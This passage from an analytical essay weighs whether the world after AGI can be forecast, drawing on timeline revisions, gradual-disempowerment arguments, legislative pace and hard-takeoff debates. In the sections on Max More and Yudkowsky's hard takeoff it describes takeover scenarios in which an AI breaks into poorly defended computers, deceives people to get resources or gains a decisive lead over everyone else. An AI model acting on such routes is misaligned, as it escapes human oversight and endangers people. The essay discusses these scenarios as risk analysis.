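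These results count against treating the panel's median of 2050 as a safe basis for planning, since the same kinds of forecasters have recently expected much nearer events to happen later than they did. The results don't show that company leaders are right about AGI, because they cover a short period in which progress accelerated, which favours whoever was most optimistic at the start.

### Revised forecasts in 2026

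If frequent revision were enough to make the path predictable, the AI Futures Project should have benefited more than most. Its members work on forecasting full time, publish their model, revise their estimates about every three months and compare their predictions with events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

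Their forecasts moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. He had thought AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's programmers, and he reduced this to one year. In August the forecasts hardly changed, and the team felt somewhat more confident in them.

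The team's view changed sharply in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from the assessment that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even using the most aggressive version of their model. On this measure, events were five months ahead of AI 2027.

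All the forecasters who contributed to the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

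This revision came from the steeper slope that METR had found, not from a break in the path. A year earlier, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought that most routes to the full automation of AI research before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough that departed from the trend (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Serious forecasters have since come to expect something similar in 2027 because of a modest change in slope.

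The new forecasts by Lifland and colleagues also vary by method, from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolating researchers' reported time savings gave the latest date. Running the existing model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's result gave the earliest. When the team also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later because growth in those runs was slower. Several methods use the same few measurements at Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

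Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many people were correcting an old mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how quickly they were progressing internally, and he argues that forecasters should have believed them months earlier. If he is right, the path could have been forecast better than it was. But Mowshowitz is uncertain about it himself. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small changes in acceleration can become "dramatic differences in when or how things happen", and that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

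Revising forecasts therefore helps, but not as much as the reply to the moving horizon requires. Although revision kept the team's estimates in line with the latest evidence, it did not give three months' warning of a change that would bring their main forecast forward by a year or more.

### Help from AI forecasters

AI is already close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Metaculus runs tournaments in which its professional forecasters compete with AI systems to predict events. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap in summer 2026 was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

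Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about a different test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the newest AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season.

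People can also use AI to improve their own forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, and newer models might help more.

A gain of that size would do little to preserve how far ahead people can forecast if change sped up. Accuracy isn't the same as range, but suppose the assistant let people foresee 25 years' worth of change instead of 20. If the pace rose tenfold, they would see only two and a half years ahead. To see 20 calendar years ahead, they would need to foresee 200 years' worth of change. AI forecasters may eventually manage that, but so far they have only roughly matched people, and on questions whose answers are known within months. Human forecasters' skill at such questions has not settled their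 disagreements about AI. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion.

### Trends and their social effects

Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do. Planning for the world after AGI also requires knowing what governments, companies and voters will do with it. A new capability can take a long time to affect society. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories saw large productivity gains only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, so the delay for AI could be far shorter, but a good forecast of what AI can do isn't enough to predict when its effects will come.

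Kokotajlo's scenarios suggest that social effects are harder to foresee than technical progress. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year description of the next five years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checks its claims and finds that the technical ones mostly came true. Kokotajlo expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then AI agents. His social predictions were less accurate. The surge of AI propaganda was smaller than he feared, the internet did not split into separate ideological camps as he expected, and he now thinks he was probably wrong that AI would change people's political views. Similarly, the technical forecasts in AI 2027 are roughly on track, but China did not centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026 as the scenario predicted.

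Nardo adds that forecasts are becoming less precise. *What 2026 Looks Like* was one person's weekend project and described a single future five years ahead. AI 2027 took a team months and looked only two years ahead, yet it gave wide ranges of dates and more than one ending. Nardo argues that this is because politics, economics and culture increasingly determine how AI develops, and nobody can extrapolate those from a graph. But AI 2027 also tried to describe an intelligence explosion, which would be hard to forecast even if politics didn't change. Two scenarios led by the same forecaster are not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

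Forecasters did get one important social question right. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none, even though they badly underestimated the technology. However, a forecast that little will change is easy to get right until a large change happens, and getting it right doesn't help predict when that will be.

Experts consider a very wide range of longer-term outcomes possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The remaining 30% went to smaller effects. A government would prepare very differently for a change on the scale of electricity than for one on the scale of the rise of humans, and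 the experts' forecast doesn't rule out either.

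## Whether present institutions would last through a gradual takeoff

Most detailed plans for the world after AGI assume that courts, markets and governments will still exist to carry them out (premise 4) and that people will have time to correct their mistakes (premise 5). One early argument for both assumptions is that the rest of the world moves slowly, however fast AI can think.

### Max More's surge

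Max More made this case in 1998, in his reply to Vinge. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned whether everything would change within weeks of something smarter existing. A mind that thinks much faster than a person still has to run experiments and wait for the results. It also needs money, willing partners, and somebody or something to do the physical work. Those partners would mostly be ordinary organisations, so the AI would have to work largely at their pace.

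More concluded that superintelligence would have continuous effects even if it arrived suddenly. It would speed up the economy gradually, producing what he called a surge. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before they redesigned their work enough to become visibly more productive. If he was right, institutions would have time to adapt even without the smooth progress in premise 1.

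The pace of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed people. In More's view, a single superintelligence would hardly affect the world economy, and physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first.

However, a lone superintelligence might not stay alone for long. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to wait for slow partners if most of them were other AI systems and robots, a change that would show up in Cotra's measure of physical progress. A system that can break into computers or deceive people can also get resources without anyone's agreement. The surrounding economy would therefore slow AI down most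 at the start of a takeoff, while people still did most of the work, and least towards the end.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller argument of the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades. They adapt a standard theory that separates an invention, the useful products that follow from it, and the diffusion of those products through society. In its later form, their account has four stages:

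| Stage | Example from software | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Research |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | Turning abilities into dependable tools |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn how to use the agents | Habits and learning |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise and laws change | Agreement among many people |

A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the methods. Adaptation is the slowest stage. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, Narayanan explains why factories took decades to gain much from electricity. One large steam engine used to drive all the machines through gears and belts, and owners at first just replaced it with electric power. To gain more, they had to rearrange their factories around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired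 workers. Narayanan thinks adaptation has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering. Coding agents speed up writing and debugging code, but those tasks made up only about a third of the job.

He also presents evidence that AI agents aren't ready to work alone. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes getting the same result every time, coping with small changes and recognising one's own failures. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, but a company can't leave it unsupervised if it might fail at any of them.

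Narayanan and Kapoor used to think AI only seemed to be spreading unusually fast, because people always find the latest change the most dramatic. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they accepted that its spread really is different, because new abilities now reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They still distinguished access from use. Almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users turned to one on any given day.

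A more important change concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, though they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan was describing it as achievable in a laboratory, and he said that their framework was correct "unless and until" something like it broke with past patterns. He still expected limits outside the laboratory to hold, such as the ten to fifteen years of clinical trials that a new medical treatment often needs. Three months after his talk, METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because it concerns methods, the stage they already expected to move fast, but the speedup does bring the exception they allow for closer.

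The post *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's inference from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, retrain its workers or draft a labour law. AI that could do these things might shorten adaptation, the stage they consider slowest. The history of electricity is good evidence about AI that people use as a tool, but it is much weaker evidence if AI can do the adapting itself.

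They doubt that such AI is coming, and in the 2025 essay they call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They describe a world of advanced AI in which people and organisations stay in control and more and more jobs consist of controlling AI. They say they don't know what would come after that. They think someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers. Their account therefore supports premise 4 for the next few decades, but doesn't forecast a world with superintelligence.

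### Whether owners would keep their property

Some people who expect superintelligence still think ownership will carry over. People and their organisations now own nearly everything. In a gradual takeoff, there is no obvious point at which ownership would reset, so people who own land and shares before AGI should still own them afterwards. Even if nobody paid for human labour any more, owners could live on the returns from their capital. If so, anyone could plan for the world after AGI by buying shares today.

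A share in a company is only a claim that others agree to honour. Courts have to recognise it, somebody has to enforce it against people or machines that would otherwise not pay, and the legislature must not tax it away. The owner also needs to be able to tell whether the AI that runs the company is cheating. Today human judges, police officers and auditors do this work, and many of them own property themselves. During a takeoff, AI could replace them one by one while the legal record of who owns what stayed the same.

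Secure legal title may not be enough either. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have considered how competition from rapidly multiplying AI workers could make basic necessities unaffordable for people, who might also be too weak to defend their property rights. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points to the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats lost power without having their estates confiscated, because the fastest growth was in factories that mostly belonged to other people.

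Suppose the world's total wealth grows by 30% a year and one family's assets grow by 5%. After twenty years, the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the total is about a seventieth of what it was. Richer buyers would outbid it for anything scarce, such as land. An investor who owned a small piece of every company would keep pace with growth, but many people own no shares at all, and some of the most valuable companies may not sell any to the public. Most people would therefore depend on governments to redistribute some of the new wealth, and governments would need a reason to do so.

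### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual takeoff could end large institutions' need for people, and with it some of the control people have over them. People control these institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly by being necessary, since no economy, state or culture has ever run without human work and thought. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

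Consumer spending accounts for around 70% of American economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, most of the money stops going to workers. Companies then earn more by serving whoever has money, which could increasingly mean other companies and their AI systems. A firm that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose its customers to one that puts AI in charge.

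States depend on people in a similar way. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of schooling and political rights to those needs. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need far less from its citizens. The closest precedent is the "rentier state", which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to the public.

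Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas need people to believe and spread them, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems also created and spread ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

Healthy institutions may not be able to make up for failing ones. If wages collapsed, for instance, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Their income would be decided by politics instead of the labor market, and companies that profit from AI will meanwhile be spending their growing wealth on lobbying.

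People as a whole could lose control even if no AI plotted against anyone and every system did exactly what its owner asked, so research that makes individual systems obedient would not be enough. This could also happen without any jump in capability, and premises 1 and 2 could both be true throughout.

Premise 4 would also be true in a superficial sense. Elections would still take place, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, write their bills and explain existing law. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might be richer than ever and still have little say in society's future. In a more extreme version, they could no longer afford food and energy. Even if a planner correctly assumed that a parliament would exist in 2050, it might not answer to voters.

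The change could also be hard to notice in time, which counts against premise 5. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so anyone watching wages for a warning would not see one until quite late.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that because governments have depended on their citizens, they will neglect them once they no longer need them. Rentier states show that governments can care less about people they don't need, but this doesn't always happen. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. But it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and no society has yet faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, in which the state needs neither.

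### Opposition and conflict

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that people would resist gradual disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of it include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. Jedlička argues that new technologies have usually provoked movements, laws and conflicts that changed how people used them, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to a door that an inventor opens, leaving people to decide whether to walk through.

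This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that each attempt at control is likely to weaken people's position somewhere else, and that a country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't. But they don't estimate how strong opposition would have to be to succeed, and Jedlička is right that the outcome depends heavily on this.

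Jedlička's alternative does not make the future easier to predict, because people respond to what they believe is coming, and their response can change the result. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence might cause political upheaval before anyone builds it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Smooth technical progress could then lead to sudden political change, with branches and reversals that nobody could extrapolate from a trend. Resistance may save people from disempowerment, but it would do so by changing institutions in ways planners can't foresee.

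Narayanan rejects the scenario on different grounds. In his talk he says a world where AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned, so he thinks policy should prevent it. He believes people can stay ahead by using AI to extend their own abilities. Companies would then still need them to decide what to build and to take responsibility for the results.

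The two sides disagree mainly about competition. If firms and armies that keep people in charge perform about as well as those that don't, laws and customs can preserve human control. But if relying on human judgment becomes a serious disadvantage, somebody will have a strong incentive to evade every such law. Narayanan's results on reliability suggest that removing people is still a poor idea for most businesses, but those results are for present models and don't show what would happen after AGI. Kulveit and colleagues consider most legal limits on AI to be stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control altogether.

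### A decisive lead without a jump

Institutions might also fail because one company, government or AI system becomes powerful enough to overrule all the others. People usually associate this danger with a hard takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, rivals should be only slightly behind the leader, and they could unite against it.

Kokotajlo challenged this reassuring view in 2019. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's picture of a transition that resembles the industrial revolution but runs ten to a hundred times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

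His reasoning resembled Cotra's point about a six-month lead. If progress becomes a hundred times faster, a lead of less than four months equals thirty years of progress at the old pace. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rival states can match the most advanced AI within months. A gap that short is reassuring at today's pace, but much less so if each month brings years of progress.

But if everyone speeds up together, followers also catch up faster. At a hundred times the old pace, they would close a four-month gap in about a day. A leader therefore gains a decisive advantage only if it speeds up before its rivals do. Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the main arguments in his post was flawed.

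That could happen without a large jump. Suppose a company begins six months ahead and uses its own unreleased AI to work ten times as fast for the next six months, while its rivals continue at the old pace. It ends up five years ahead, measured at the old pace. With the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic, it would end up only one year ahead. The danger therefore depends on how far AI research accelerates and how long the leader can keep its methods to itself.

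Narayanan argues that no country will gain the economic rewards of AI just by reaching a milestone first, because those rewards depend on slow adaptation throughout society. This is a good argument about national income but a less convincing one about military power, since a government can put a new weapon into service without reorganising its whole economy.

### Legislatures and model releases

Whether people would have time to correct mistakes depends on how quickly their institutions act compared with how quickly AI changes. Anthropic's model announcements give a rough idea of the technical pace. The company announced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, which is about one model every eleven weeks.

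Lawmakers have worked much more slowly. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. The Commission had to wait until August 2026 before it could fine the makers of general-purpose models under the act. California was quicker with SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, and it took effect a year later, although the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. The last column of the table gives the number of models that a company would announce in the same time at Anthropic's recent pace:

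| Process | Length | Models, at one every eleven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | About 15 |
| AI Act, from proposal to fines for general-purpose models | 63 months | About 25 |
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | About 5 |

Some of these models were only minor updates. The larger steps, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and then to Mythos, came five or six months apart. Google's pace was similar. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter that it launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Flash. At that pace, California passed its law and put it into effect within about two model generations, while the full European process would span about twelve.

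A law doesn't have to be rewritten for every model. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, so the act applies to models that nobody had built when it passed. Legislators need to start again only when AI creates a kind of problem they hadn't provided for, as ChatGPT did. The Commission's original proposal came out nineteen months before ChatGPT and contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them while negotiating the rest. They managed it, but a surprise of that size every year would have kept them permanently behind.

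Kapoor and Narayanan would rely less on predicting such surprises and more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall how the early internet gave attackers such a sudden advantage that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies eventually learned to release fixes quickly, test their software automatically and pay outsiders who reported flaws. People did correct the mistake in time, but the harm was limited enough for everyone to recover and try again.

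They say governments are badly prepared to repeat this with AI. Decades of new procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened the American state. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both optimists and pessimists about AI support, such as audits and protection for safety researchers. They think restricting the most dangerous models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best.

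They also accept that attackers don't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI. A hospital has to find money for better security, train its staff and replace old equipment, while a criminal may need only to download a model. Slow adoption gives workers more time to adjust, but it can also leave hospitals, schools and power grids undefended for years against attackers who adopt AI immediately.

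## Whether a hard takeoff leaves the future unknowable

People can sometimes foresee a good deal about a sudden change, so even a hard takeoff, which lasts hours to months, may not leave the future unknowable. Those who base the case for planning on a gradual takeoff seem to concede that Vinge's wall would still prevent prediction in a hard one, but they may not need to.

### The case for a sudden break

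Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the hard takeoff. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more machines legally. The extra computing power lets it make each improvement sooner, and each improvement now benefits a much larger system. Yudkowsky noted that human brains took five million years to grow about fivefold, while a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

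*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a more recent version in which better software is enough to keep progress accelerating without new hardware.

These mechanisms could make a takeoff sudden, but they don't show that its result would be impossible to foresee. Yudkowsky gave a separate reason to think it would be in 1998, in a discussion Hanson organised about Vinge's idea. In the first of two stages he described, which might last a generation, the first superhuman minds speed up progress and disrupt society. In the second, an AI that may begin far below human level rewrites itself into a superintelligence, possibly within a fraction of a second.

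Yudkowsky thought people made a mistake as soon as they asked how superintelligence would change our world. They pictured the present world with one thing altered and filled in the rest with their ordinary assumptions. Those assumptions summarise what people have observed, which depends on evolution, on how matter behaves at large scales and on how mortal beings compete. He argued that none of these would survive. A superintelligence could undo anything evolution had produced. It could turn ordinary objects into computers, which would no longer behave like ordinary objects. Theories of competition assume several agents with conflicting goals and limited resources, but there might be only one agent or no conflict. He would therefore accept an argument about life after superintelligence only if someone could program it into an AI that started with no human assumptions.

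Yudkowsky answered "yes" to the question of whether the singularity would happen and "no" to whether people could avoid it. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

This argument is stronger than the one based on the difficulty of imagining clever minds. It contradicts premise 3, that each stage resembles the last closely enough to be a guide, and it explains why speed matters. In a sudden takeoff, people would have only the old regularities to rely on, because they wouldn't have time to watch them fail and learn new ones as they could in a gradual takeoff.

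But Yudkowsky went beyond "Mu" in the same contribution, predicting that superintelligences would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. He thought that if they exterminated humanity, their reasons would be so compelling that their victims would agree if they were clever enough. He admitted that he couldn't model any of this or be sure of it, yet he was confident enough to give his first loyalty to the singularity rather than to humanity. Yudkowsky (1998) also told the mailing list that unknowability was part of his concept of the singularity, so he was forecasting what mattered most about a future he called unknowable.

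### Losing to a chess master

Yudkowsky later gave up the claim that the future would be unknowable. He distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity (Yudkowsky, 2007). The first expects technology to follow smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when each invention will arrive. The second, which he attributed to Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as clever. The third, his own and Good's, expects a feedback loop that rapidly produces superintelligence. He thought the moderate versions of these ideas supported one another, but the strong versions tended to conflict. For example, someone who uses today's trends to forecast 2099 assumes both that superhuman minds are predictable and that they won't speed up progress.

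In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky used chess to explain what people can know about a cleverer mind. He couldn't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. He couldn't even predict how Kasparov's moves would differ from an ordinary grandmaster's, because for both players he could only guess at the best move. But he could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat the grandmaster.

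An amateur playing Kasparov might guess each of his moves correctly one time in three. The chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in twelve billion billion, but the amateur can be almost certain of losing. Forecasters normally predict one step at a time, so their errors build up. Here they can skip the steps, because Kasparov will choose whichever moves lead to a win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped found, shows how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose someone assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The person has identical expectations about each program's next move but very different expectations about who will win. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably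 better than the person realized, so its opponent should expect to do worse, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

As a mind becomes more capable, people become less sure what it will do but more sure what the result will be. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

The method works only if people know what the mind wants. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he knows where they will end up because he knows his friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. If he didn't know his friend's intentions, he could conclude from the good driving only that they would arrive wherever the friend wanted to go.

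Resources matter as well as skill. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes ten games between an amateur and Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. Stockfish started each game without its queen, and the amateur lost only once. Someone who knew only that Stockfish was the better player would have predicted the wrong winner. A superintelligence might similarly fail if it began with little money, few computers and no allies. But nobody can list in advance everything it might do in the world, whereas a novice can be sure that a chess program won't reach out and knock over the pieces, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes.

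### Forecasting an AI's goals

When nobody knows an AI's goals, Yudkowsky relies on what he calls an "antiprediction". In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he describes a man who put his odds of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. "You won't win" only reflects how few of the possible draws would make him rich, though it may sound to him like a bold forecast. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to AI in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. He writes that people could predict that a badly designed AI's goals would fall outside the small set that is good for humans, even though nobody could predict exactly what those goals would be.

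Yudkowsky has since become much more confident. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes an analogy from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Physicists can't calculate the exact path a melting ice cube will take, but they know it will melt, because almost every path ends with the ice melted. Quirk thinks this is a good way to approach the subject but objects that the comparison suggests the certainty of a natural law. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book, likewise argues that the case for doom rests on three unsettled questions.

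The lottery comparison has a weakness. The man can find his odds by counting combinations because the balls are drawn at random. Engineers, however, try to shape an AI's goals by training it on human writing, rewarding some kinds of behaviour and testing the result. These methods may well fail, but nobody can discover how often by counting the goals an AI could conceivably have.

Counting can also give different answers on different scales. Yudkowsky argued that an AI which improved itself explosively would probably take less than a week or more than a century. He measured time in powers of ten, from the shortest interval in physics to the age of the universe, and on that scale the gap between a week and a century is small. On a scale of days, the gap is nearly the whole century, so the same reasoning would favour a time within it. Yudkowsky himself called this version of the argument naive.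 METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in about a year doesn't fit the prediction well, but it isn't a full test because people still do part of that work.

Yudkowsky has also reversed his forecast of the kind of outcome. In 1998 he expected superintelligence to do what is right, and in 2025 he expected it to kill everyone. Both times he thought a far cleverer mind would get what it wanted, but he changed his view of what it would want, and the chess example can't settle that.

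### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom had already questioned, in the 1998 discussion, whether a sudden takeoff would make the future unknowable. He found three claims in Vinge's idea: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would exist, and that nobody could predict what followed. Bostrom was "not at all sure" that the third would hold even if the first two did. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the idea's definition, because this stopped them from thinking further.

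Bostrom pointed out that the third claim is very strong. It means that people *can't* know much about the world after superintelligence, however hard they try, not just that they know little now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to work toward a good singularity, since they couldn't predict the effects of anything they did.

This shows that a person can't consistently believe in total unpredictability and also work to make AI safe. It doesn't prove that the future is predictable, because the world might really be beyond anyone's power to steer. Even then, people who liked the present world could still make one choice, to try to delay superintelligence, just as someone might refuse to swap their house for the unknown contents of a sealed box.

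Bostrom offered three kinds of prediction that might hold after the singularity. The first was that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are too strange to interact with. Physics limits how fast the sphere could grow, but the prediction also assumes that the superintelligence would want to expand. That is plausible for the many goals that more matter and energy would serve, but not for every goal.

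The second kind of prediction applied if several independent agents competed. Bostrom thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For instance, if two AIs both need energy and one can produce it more cheaply, they have a reason to trade, whatever else they are thinking about. But he suspected there might not be several competing agents.

Hanson had defended similar reasoning two months earlier. Dan Clemmensen, a member of the mailing list, claimed that nobody could put a probability on any action of a superintelligence unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson (1998) replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that didn't mean other people couldn't. He offered a paper of his own that derived predictions mathematically. Clemmensen (1998) answered that the paper began from "reasonable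 but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it.

Bostrom's third ground was that people should be able to influence the values of the first superintelligence, because they will create it or become it. It could then use its advanced technology to make the world match those values very closely. To foresee the distant future, a forecaster would only have to work out which values the most influential people were likely to hold when the system was built. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because each plausible set of values would lead along its own track to a particular end. If the builders valued only pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible.

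He recognised that this had limits, since people might know that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible without being able to calculate what arrangement of matter would produce it or imagine how it would feel. He also accepted that the builders might give the system the wrong values by accident, though he called that a serious mistake.

The track hypothesis is most useful if builders can reliably give an AI the values they choose. Yudkowsky came to think that they would almost certainly fail, which changes the forecast but does not make the future unknowable. The future is hardest to predict if builders partly succeed, because a forecaster would have to know which few of their values the AI had lost or distorted.

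### Physical and computational limits

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another contributor in 1998, began by asking what "unpredictable" means. An event is predictable to some extent if people have good reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By that standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since people could at least rule some things out.

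Some of his exclusions came from physics. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so such signals are almost certainly impossible, even for a superintelligence. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so people may be able to find more limits on future technology without any new physics.

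Computer science rules out other possibilities. Researchers have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A superintelligence could solve it in principle, but would run out of time or memory even on inputs of modest size.

AI Impacts has since added an example from chaos theory. When a pinball bounces between round disks, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each collision. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks themselves. No mind could predict the ball's path beyond that, because nobody can measure its starting position precisely enough. So even a superintelligence would find parts of the future unpredictable, and people can know this in advance.

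Such limits narrow the possibilities, but most don't help answer planners' questions. If an AI on Earth sent instructions to a colony ten light years away, it would wait at least twenty years for a reply. Planners can infer from this that nobody could manage the colony minute by minute from Earth, but not who would own it or whether anyone would live there. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since they forecast these so badly in their own society.

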